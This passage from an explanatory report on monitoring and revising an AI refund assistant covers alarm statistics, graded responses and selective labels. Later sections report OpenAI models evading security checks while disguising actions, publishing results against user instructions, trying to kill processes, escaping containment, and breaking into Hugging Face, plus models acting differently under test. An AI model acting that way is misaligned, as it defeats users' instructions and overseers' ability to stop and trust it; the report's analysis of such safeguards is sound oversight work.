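At a 2% error rate, the sum rises by 0.5 a day on average, so it takes about 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 days to reach the limit of 5. A fuller calculation, which allows for the floor at zero and for jumps past the limit, gives 10.4 days. At 1%, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in 430 days.

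| Rule, with 100 audits a day | Average days to an alarm at 2% | Average days between false alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in one day | 7 | 54 |
| 5 or more errors in one day | 20 | 290 |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 3 | 7 | 82 |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 5 | 10 | 430 |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 8 | 16 | about 4,500 |

The cumulative sum with *h* = 5 detects the change twice as fast as a rule of five errors in one day, and it raises fewer false alarms. The advantage depends on the size of the change. *XCHART Statement*, in the manual for the SAS statistics package, says cumulative sums are more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Going from one error a day to two is a shift of about one standard deviation.

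Raising *h* by one roughly doubles the time between false alarms but delays a real alarm by about two days. At a 2% error rate, the assistant makes about 67 extra errors in those two days, which cost the retailer around $3,300 at $50 each. If investigating a false alarm takes staff only an afternoon, *h* = 8 is probably too high.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured a similar trade-off on models that predict the risk of 16 diseases. It simulated a change in each of 48 runs. Doubling the alarm threshold cut the number of runs with false alarms from 11 to 3. But missed changes rose from 7 to 10, and the average delay in detecting the others rose from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9.

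The allowance *k* matters too. If the error rate rises only to 1.4%, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm may take months. The retailer would need a smaller *k* to detect this rise sooner, and a larger *h* to limit false alarms.

A hundred audits a day would cost $9,000 a month, three times what the retailer planned to spend on its main audit. At 1,000 audits a month, collecting the same evidence takes about a month instead of ten days. If the auditors also have to wait three weeks for warehouse inspections, the alarm comes more than seven weeks after the change, and by then the assistant has made about 1,700 extra errors.

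### Tests that stay valid at every look

A cumulative sum limits the average rate of false alarms, but some will still occur. Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often staff check the results.

The test works like a series of bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Each wrong decision in the audit doubles the money, and each right one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the rate is still 1%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The chance that fair bets ever turn $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The retailer can therefore check the total after every audited decision and raise an alarm at $20, and the chance of a false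 alarm will be at most 5% however long the test runs.

If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm takes about 830 audits on average, slightly more than the 790 for a single test. But if the assistant first runs at 1% for 1,000 audits, the $1 will typically shrink to about four cents, and a later change will take much longer to detect. The retailer can top the money back up to $1 whenever it falls lower. This turns the bets into a form of cumulative sum, and the guarantee becomes a long average wait between false alarms.

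*What Changed?* (2026) found that a betting test had no false alarms in its simulations but took 20% longer to detect a change. Betting tests also suit free text, because the classic methods often need to know how the data were distributed before the change, which is unrealistic for such data (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026). The retailer knows its baseline when it counts audited errors, so an ordinary cumulative sum is good enough there.

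### How detectors compare in tests

A judge model may change without notice, which could easily affect the retailer. If the judge's scores fall, staff can't tell whether the assistant has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li compared three detectors for this problem. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-scored examples and have the current judge rescore them regularly. The examples never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge has changed.

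The experiment used two public collections of human-rated texts, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items. After item 300, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judge scored one of 200 fixed examples at every fifth item. Li repeated each condition 60 times.

When nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level, rerun on a moving window after each new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries. Page-Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum that Li calibrated on separate runs, gave false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs, but it detected the new judge in only 8% of runs on answers and 40% on summaries. A betting test gave false alarms in about 3% of runs and detected the new judge in 97% and 83%. Li designed the betting test, and the runs reused stored texts, so results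 on a live system might be less clear. But repeating a 5% test after every score can be expected to produce many false alarms.

The monitor needs enough fixed examples, scored often enough, to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, using 50 examples and scoring one at every twentieth item, the monitor wrongly indicated a change in the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. This error never occurred with 200 examples and one scored at every fifth item.

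*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors that compare inputs and don't need to know the correct answers. The study simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset with 14 features, and repeated each setting five times. One detector, the population stability index (PSI), divides each feature into ten ranges and compares the share of cases in each range with a reference set. Companies commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. When nothing had changed, PSI still raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 cases, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than one day with batches of 250. The small batches caused false alarms because chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 9/*n* for *n* cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases, and the alarm goes off if any feature exceeds 0.2.

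The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and caught up to 90% of the days with a large shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features at once, had equally few false alarms but caught almost none of the shifts. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds substantially reduce false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without them. The finding about small batches is more convincing than the ranking of the tests.

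*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compared drift detectors across many datasets and found that none was clearly best. ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of data, was among the fastest but prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley had few false alarms but was slow.

### Monitoring with few labels

The most important tests all need labels, which are the correct answers for individual cases, and there is little research on monitoring without them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reviews research on monitoring and lists six studies that aimed to work without labels and two that aimed to work with a limited number.

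Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage as an open problem. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They suggest testing first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance, and then identifying the patients affected. To reduce the number of labels needed, they suggest choosing which cases to label and substituting outcomes that are known sooner, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. They argue for an approach but report no experiments of their own, and they don't cover generative models such as the one behind the refund assistant.

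The retailer could choose its audits better with the judge model from its monitoring plan. The judge in the earlier example flags 3,770 decisions a month, 800 of them wrong, and misses 200 errors among the other 96,230. Staff could audit 260 flagged decisions and 740 of the others, choosing at random within each group. They would then combine the two error rates in proportion to the groups' real sizes:

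overall error rate = 0.0377 × (rate among flagged) + 0.9623 × (rate among the rest)

This method gives the right answer on average, even if the judge is poor. With a judge this good, 1,000 audits give an estimate about as precise as 2,800 chosen purely at random. The weak point is the unflagged group, where staff would find only one or two errors, each representing 130.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) also samples the likelier errors more often within each group. Marsigli, who works at Amazon, proves that under mild conditions the combined method is more accurate than either part alone. It works with rough guesses about where the errors are, though very bad guesses can remove the benefit.

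The timing of audits also affects how soon a change is detected. A retailer that audits one decision in 100 may have to wait 99 decisions after a change for its first evidence. Cao proves that rules which use only past audits can't avoid this kind of delay. A change in the inputs, which costs nothing to observe, can trigger extra audits sooner. Cao tested each approach and a combination of the two on the Californian income model, with 500 runs per setting. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm, with each run cut off at 200,000 cases.

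| Share of cases labelled before any change | Harmful change in inputs: audits triggered by inputs | Same change: best rule using past audits only | No change in inputs: triggered by inputs | No change in inputs: past audits only | No change in inputs: both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 136,060 | 4,906 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 | 5.7–5.9 times as long | 171,413 | 8,417 | 17,597 |
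| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long | 193,622 | 18,957 | 41,934 |

Monitoring the inputs detects a harmful change much faster if the change alters them, but is nearly useless otherwise. At the smallest budget, the input trigger missed 458 of the 500 changes that didn't affect the inputs. Errors were far more common in Cao's data than in the retailer's, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same detection delays, but the reasons for combining the methods probably still apply.

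Harmless changes can make the input trigger very expensive. After the move to DC, where the model did better than before, the trigger flagged 99.8% of cases for labeling. If the bedding sale set off the retailer's trigger as often, auditing nearly all of a month's 100,000 requests would cost about $300,000. The retailer would need a cap on triggered audits and a rule for ending them once enough had found no problems.

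Some methods estimate performance with few labels or none. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) track gradual changes in the inputs and request labels when their performance estimate becomes too uncertain. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The method's detection rates varied noticeably from run to run, so it needs careful tuning.

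Another common approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates tend to be too optimistic when the right answers change. After the retailer extended its deadline, for example, the assistant would keep confidently refusing the lamp returned after 45 days, and a monitor based on its confidence would count each refusal as correct. The approach is tempting when outcomes take a long time to arrive. The same paper reports that payment companies often wait 120 days or more to evaluate their fraud models.

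## Responding to a problem and revising the policy

When an alarm goes off, the retailer usually has to act before it knows the cause. The error rate may really have doubled, or the auditors may have happened to sample more errors than usual that fortnight. Staff need a temporary response that limits the damage while they investigate. Deciding whether to change the assistant or its rules takes longer.

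### Graded responses

In the example, the retailer agrees on five responses before launch, so that nobody has to invent one at midnight.

| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | What staff must show before normal service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching: audit more decisions | The cumulative sum crosses its limit, or several complaints describe the same new problem | Any analyst | A larger audit finds no increase, or staff have found the cause |
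| Narrower use: stop handling one language, product or type of claim | Errors cluster in one group, such as the 6% among Spanish requests | Refunds manager | A fresh audit puts that group back within its limit |
| Human approval: the assistant proposes and a person decides | The overall error rate passes 2%, or a new fraud gets past the checks | Refunds manager | The assistant's proposals match the reviewers' decisions closely enough |
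| Return to an earlier version | Errors rise soon after a change to the model, prompt or policy | Engineer on duty | The corrected version handles the failed cases and passes the usual tests |
| Full stop | A breach of a zero limit, payments beyond a cap, or loss of the logs | Anyone on duty | Staff know the cause and have tested the fix, and a senior manager outside the team agrees |

Narrowing the system's use keeps most of the service running, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways but left them on city streets. Requiring human approval is expensive, but it produces evidence, because the retailer can compare a human decision with each proposal the assistant makes. If a tenth of all claims rest on a photograph alone, reviewing those 10,000 claims would take about five full-time employees and cost $30,000 a month. Stopping the system completely produces no new decisions to compare, so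 staff have to rely on replaying old ones.

Returning to an earlier version is quick if that version still exists, and OpenAI did it in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But if a retailer rents its model, the developer may have withdrawn the old one. Restoring an old policy may also reopen a loophole that the new one had closed, and an old model with a new prompt may be an untested combination. *AI Governance Control Stack*, by Morgan (2026), proposes putting the model version, datasets, settings and policies in one numbered bundle, so that staff could restore them all together. The proposal draws on earlier literature, and Morgan hasn't tested it on a working system.

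Staff need more evidence to restore service than to raise an alarm. In the earlier calculation, 790 audits gave the retailer an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. If the retailer now wants to show that the rate is below 2%, with only a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an assistant that is still at 2%, it needs about 990 audits with no more than 12 errors. An assistant that has returned to 1% will pass this check about four times in five.

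A mistaken pause usually does little harm by comparison. An hour's pause delays about 140 refund requests, so anyone on duty may order one, but only a senior manager may end it.

Staff can also lose time debating whether an alarm is real. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set a 30-minute deadline for this. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the company's safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within that time that the alarm is false. Under the same rule, the refund assistant would decide about 70 more requests while staff investigated, and could pay out at most $14,000.

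### Making sure that the stop works

An attempt to shut down an AI system can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

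In November, OpenAI described Control Room, the tool that halts output on its research computers within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how it works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or orders a pause by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. A model can't produce text or actions without computing, which its job has to request repeatedly. At the next request, the computing system checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh.

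日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that the stop acts on the shared computing system, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the computing system refuses every request that Control Room covers until Control Room is working again. It covers all of OpenAI's research on its most capable ("frontier") models, and the company is extending it to other research. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own arrangements for taking models offline.

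Failing closed can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If the retailer's permission service went down on a busy Saturday, failing closed would hold up thousands of honest refunds, while failing open would let the assistant pay claims nobody had checked. The retailer could hold all payments but let the assistant keep collecting photographs and order numbers, so customers wouldn't have to start again.

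The retailer also needs to be able to stop payments already under way. Blocking the model's further output doesn't stop a refund it has already ordered, so the payment system needs its own stop. A drill every few months, on the live system at a quiet hour, would show how long each stop takes and could reveal failures like the one in September with little effort.

### Finding the cause

Suppose 40 sets of sheets come back untorn after the assistant has paid for them. Staff first sort the cases by date and version, because a cluster after a model update suggests a different cause from a slow rise over months. They then give the same photographs and the written rule to two experienced reviewers who don't know what the assistant decided.

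If the reviewers refuse 35 of the 40 claims, the rule works and the assistant is misapplying it. The retailer should fix the assistant by changing its prompt, retraining it or switching to another model. If the fraud screen scored most of these claims just below its threshold, lowering the threshold may be enough. But if the reviewers approve 35 claims, they followed the rule and got the same bad result, so the retailer has to rewrite the rule. If no rule could separate real tears from faked ones using a photograph alone, the retailer should change the permitted use so that the assistant no longer handles such claims.

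Retiring the assistant is harder to justify on cost. Having people decide all 100,000 requests would cost $300,000 a month. With monitoring at $6,500 and errors at $50 each, the assistant would have to make nearly 6,000 errors a month, three times what the retailer tolerates, before people became cheaper. This assumes that people make no mistakes and leaves out the cost of running the model. If the retailer did retire the assistant, it would probably be because of harms that the $50 doesn't include, such as a leak of payment details that staff can't explain or prevent.

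In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), Chris Argyris distinguished two kinds of correction. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the existing policies and aims. In double-loop learning, they also question those policies and aims. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat set at 68 degrees that turns the heating on when a room gets too cold. Double-loop learning would also involve questioning whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

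Moving the fraud threshold is single-loop learning, even if a committee spends a month on it. The retailer begins double-loop learning when somebody asks why it refunds damaged sheets before seeing them. Argyris thought that organisations discourage such questions, and described a company that lost more than $100 million on a failing product. At least five employees had known the product was failing six years before the company dropped it. Warehouse workers may also know early on that a refund rule is bad. The retailer could require a review of the rule itself whenever staff have fixed the same kind of error three times in a year.

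### A proposal to raise the limit to $300

Some revisions begin with an opportunity instead of a failure. Each month, people review 3,000 refund requests above the assistant's $200 limit. Suppose 2,000 of them are for $300 or less and average $250, and the refunds team proposes letting the assistant decide those too.

In its proposal, the team writes down the new rule, the expected benefit and what would count as failure. At $3 a review, the change would save $6,000 a month. Each wrongful payment would cost about $250, so about 24 a month would cancel the saving.

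In a replay test, the retailer reruns the past year's 24,000 claims between $200 and $300 under the new rule. People decided all of these claims, so the retailer can compare their decisions with the assistant's. The two differ in 480 cases. Reviewers re-examine these cases and find that the assistant would have wrongly paid 200 claims and wrongly refused 100. The other 180 have no clear answer. That comes to about 17 wrongful payments a month, costing $4,200, and eight wrongful refusals, costing about $330 at $40 each. The net gain falls to roughly $1,500 a month.

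The replay leaves out fakes that fooled both the assistant and the reviewers. It also can't show how people will behave once the limit changes. Some fraudsters may now claim $190 because they have learned that larger claims go to a person. An increase of $100 each in just 15 undetected frauds a month would erase the remaining gain. Staff can check the existing data for claims bunched just below $200, which would be a warning sign.

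**Approval.** The refunds team would have less work under its own proposal, so somebody else should decide, perhaps the head of payments, with advice from the fraud team. A live trial couldn't settle the matter quickly, because staff would have to audit about 4,900 claims to tell the replay's rate of wrongful payments (0.83%) from the break-even rate (1.2%). That would take nearly two and a half months at full volume and use up about ten months of the expected gain.

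The head of payments might then ask about a narrower change. Suppose the retailer already waits for the goods to come back before paying in half of the 2,000 claims. The warehouse would catch nearly all the bad claims in that half. Raising the limit only there would save $3,000 in reviews and cost about $170 in wrongful refusals, for a gain of about $2,800. The full proposal gains less because it loses money on the other half. The head of payments approves the narrower change as version 4.0 of the policy and records the evidence and reasons beside it, while version 3.2 stays ready for use.

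The retailer releases version 4.0 in stages, starting with a randomly chosen fifth of customers for the first month. These customers send about 200 of the affected claims in that time, and staff audit every one. The replay suggests there will be about one error, and the retailer agrees beforehand to go back to version 3.2 if there are four or more. The chance of going back needlessly is about 1% if the replay's estimate is right, and the chance of going back rises to about 85% if the true error rate is 3%.

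OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a similar order for whole models, from research in isolation to use by staff and then public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before it enters each new stage. Before staff may use the model outside isolation, one test reruns records of the company's own programming work to see how the model behaves. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

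Three months after full release, the retailer compares the results with the proposal. It counts errors and appeals, and checks whether claims now bunch just below $300. The new limit expires on that date unless somebody renews it, because a busy team could otherwise easily skip the check.

### OpenAI's pause in the use of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a real case of this kind of revision. The company had built an unreleased model to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, with limited access and under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed.

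Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. In one case, it published a result on a public website although its user had told it to post only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly took the result down, but other people had already used it in their own work. In another case, a security check blocked the model, which then disguised what it was doing to avoid detection and openly stated that it was avoiding the check.

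OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the observed failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session as it unfolds, instead of one action at a time.

The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. The retailer would have the same problem if it let its refunds team overrule every alarm about refunds.

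Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The company had deliberately made the first version cautious and was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt less.

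The account gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell whether "considerably more" means a rise from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%. It also omits the number of cases and the false alarm rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, partly because of chance and partly because the company couldn't recreate the original conditions perfectly. When a bad action didn't recur, the replay couldn't test whether the monitor would catch it. The severity ratings depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command happened to time out.

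### Whether patching hides deeper faults

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but objected to the remedy. Mowshowitz argued that the model's underlying fault was prioritising task completion over its instructions and what the user plainly wanted. Better memory for instructions would not fix this, because the model had hardly forgotten its restrictions. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI was mostly catching attempts to get around the restrictions without addressing why the model made them.

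Patches of this kind might work for now but fail later, because a more capable model will find ways round its limits that nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz argues that models have so far mostly revealed their escapes by reporting that they had finished the task, and that a more strategic model might keep quiet. Training against each observed failure could teach a model to hide its aims. Mowshowitz says a developer that keeps patching only the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb", but accepts that releasing a system in stages can work if the developer uses what it learns to find the underlying problem.

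OpenAI argues in its account that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company has to learn from limited use and be able to pause. This partly answers Mowshowitz. Two OpenAI employees made related points, though neither was replying to him. Dean W. Ball recommended careful measurement, an engineering mentality and openness. The other, who posts as roon, took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this set back its own progress.

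Both positions allow the use of monitors, but they differ over what should count as a repair. A higher catch rate shows that the monitor has improved, while fewer attempts in situations the developer did not train on would suggest that the model has improved. OpenAI published neither figure. The pause was clearly worthwhile, but a count of attempts before and after the training would have made the case for restoring access much stronger.

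Two other incidents give the objection more weight. In early July, before OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring at the time concentrated on use by staff and on the training of frontier models, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Safeguards built around failures in staff use apparently did little to prevent a failure in an evaluation elsewhere in the company. After the escape in September, OpenAI went further. TechSpot reports that it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend. Mowshowitz had suggested a similar remedy in July, while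 conceding that it then looked unreasonably demanding.

### The August 2026 pause and the Preparedness Framework

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used several of the graded responses at once. It immediately paused the use of frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining projects individually to decide which could resume. It gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems.

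On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

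OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each level of ability requires. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI wrote most of the framework in December 2023. By August 2026 it had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release.

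This comes closer to Argyris's double loop, because OpenAI was questioning where its rules should apply as well as whether staff had followed them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so checks that apply only at release would have come too late. But revising the rules took longer than the emergency measures. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI called such rigour an aspiration and was still developing a framework to turn the practices into rules.

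### Changes approved in advance

An organisation that changes its system often may not want to seek full approval for each change. Makers of medical devices face this problem because a significant change to an authorised device can require a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

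The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan for modifying a device contain three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining on new images or supporting another type of scanner. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, including the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

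The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund limit. For refunds paid after the goods come back, the limit might rise in steps of $25 up to $300. Each step would require a replay test and a month of audits in which errors stayed below a number fixed in advance. The head of payments would approve the plan once, and the limit would stay where it was if a test failed.

A plan like this also requires staff to choose the passing score before they see any results, so they can't lower it to suit a version they have spent months building. But the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. If faked photographs appeared, the retailer might need a completely different refund rule, which would have to go through an ordinary review. Even a foreseen change can become unsafe if conditions shift, so the retailer should let the fraud team suspend the plan.

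### Should loosening a rule need more evidence?

There are good reasons to demand more evidence before loosening a rule than before tightening one. People often notice the harm from a loose rule late or not at all, as with undetected fraud. Some harm is permanent, as OpenAI found when people had already used its model's result. The people who propose looser rules often benefit from them, like the refunds team with its lighter workload.

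However, if tightening always needs less evidence than loosening, the rules will tend to become stricter after every incident and rarely relax. Tightening also harms people. The fraud screen would flag about 800 more honest customers a month under the stricter Setting A than under Setting B, which would weaken those customers' protection against wrongful refusal. It can therefore be unclear which change is more cautious.

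Time limits are a reasonable compromise. The retailer could tighten a rule at once on weak evidence, for example after ten suspicious claims. The change would lapse after 30 days unless staff showed that it helped more than it hurt. Permanently tightening or loosening a rule would need a replay test and a staged release. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5's filters, which it made broad at launch and later narrowed.

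The evidence needed to justify a change should then depend on the worst plausible result and whether the retailer could undo it. If the retailer raises the refund limit, a monthly cap can contain the losses, and the retailer can restore the old limit in a minute. Letting the assistant email payment details to outside addresses would risk leaks that nobody could undo. A month of clean audits wouldn't justify that change, because sampling can't verify that there are no leaks.

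## How feedback can mislead policy

The retailer uses replay tests, audits and complaints to guide its revisions, but all of this evidence comes from a system already running under the retailer's rules. Those rules affect which claims a person examines, which outcomes are recorded and how customers behave. Staff can therefore choose the wrong change even if they count everything correctly.

### Frauds that the screen hides

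Suppose the retailer runs its fraud screen at the stricter Setting A, which catches 180 of the month's 200 frauds. The screen flags 1,178 requests, and the 98,822 it leaves unflagged include the other 20 frauds. Staff review every flag, so they learn a lot about false flags but almost nothing about misses. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged requests would find 0.2 frauds on average, and about four audits in five would find none. For a 95% chance of finding even one, auditors would have to check about 14,800 requests at a cost of over $44,000, assuming they recognise any fraud they check.

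The monthly count of confirmed fraud can fall because the screen is missing more of it. Suppose a third of the fraudsters switch to a new kind of fake photograph that the screen can't detect. The screen now catches about 120 frauds instead of 180, and misses 80 instead of 20. A manager who looks only at confirmed cases will conclude that fraud has fallen by a third and may propose loosening the screen, which would let more fraud through.

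If the retailer refuses flagged claims automatically, it also stops learning about false flags, because nobody finds out which refused customers were honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. When a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right.

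Selective labels can also make the next version of a model worse. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a fraud model that blocks suspicious payments at the payment company Stripe. A year later, the company trains a new model with the same method and amount of data, but it performs much worse in tests. The old model had blocked the payments it scored as most suspicious, so the new model's training data didn't show whether those payments were fraudulent. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop.

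### Releasing some cases and planting others

Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's worked example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The company releases 5% of them, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are probably fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold and go through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and 80% of its flags are correct.

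A company can get more information for the same loss by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. It then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a one-in-five chance counts as five.

If the retailer refused flagged claims automatically, releasing 5% of them would mean paying about 59 claims a month. About nine would be fraudulent, at a cost of roughly $1,350. The retailer could instead have staff investigate a random 59 before refusing them, which avoids the loss but relies on the investigators' judgment. Both methods measure false flags, but neither finds the 20 misses. Stripe eventually learns of fraud it missed because cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. The retailer has no similar evidence, since nobody disputes a refund for sheets that were never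 torn.

Planted test cases can help estimate how many frauds the screen misses. Staff submit invented fraudulent claims and count how many it catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for claims of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Planted claims can also test the reviewers, if they don't know which claims are fake. But staff can plant only the kinds of fraud they can imagine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check on the commands run by the company's coding agent missed 7% of attacks that outside testers had designed to defeat it, and similarly cautions against treating that figure as the miss rate in ordinary use. Some AI models also behave differently when they appear to be under test, so planted cases may make a model look safer than it is.

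The retailer can also search where misses are most likely. If all 20 missed frauds were among the 10,000 claims a month that rest on a photograph alone, staff would need to investigate about 1,500 of those claims, instead of 14,800 requests of every kind, for a 95% chance of finding one. At $15 per thorough investigation, the retailer would still spend $22,500 a month looking for frauds worth $3,000.

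The 100 investigations in the retailer's monitoring plan are more worthwhile. They will usually find no misses while there are only 20 a month, but if misses rose to 300 a month, they would find at least one in about 95% of months. Staff should also keep auditing some claims of other kinds, since a new fraud may not involve a photograph.

### When a good system looks bad

A system's measured performance can fall because people follow its good advice. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models on Stanford hospital records to identify laboratory tests whose results were so predictable that doctors didn't need to order them. The researchers then simulated what would happen if doctors followed the models' advice. The easiest cases disappeared from the data because nobody ran those tests, and the models looked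 worse on the harder cases that remained. A common measure of how well a model separates normal from abnormal results came out as much as 20% too low. A hospital that relied on this figure might have withdrawn a useful tool.

Corbin and colleagues corrected the error by randomly withholding some alerts, so that doctors still ordered a few of the predictable tests, and by giving those results extra weight. The direction of the bias depends on which cases lack known outcomes. In a separate simulation with a true catch rate of 75%, the apparent rate was 63% when hard cases were more likely to have known outcomes and 85% when easy ones were.

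Successful treatment can also distort measures of a model's performance. If a model predicts that a patient will fall seriously ill, and a doctor's treatment prevents it, the correct warning later looks like a false alarm. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect and found that when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent catch rate was off by about 40%, although the model had not changed.

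Randomly withholding warnings would reveal the true rate, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this could put patients at risk once doctors rely on the tool. They propose estimating how many patients would have become ill without treatment. That requires a good model of the treatment's effect and the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The retailer has an easier choice, because releasing a fraudulent claim costs it about $150 and doesn't endanger anyone.

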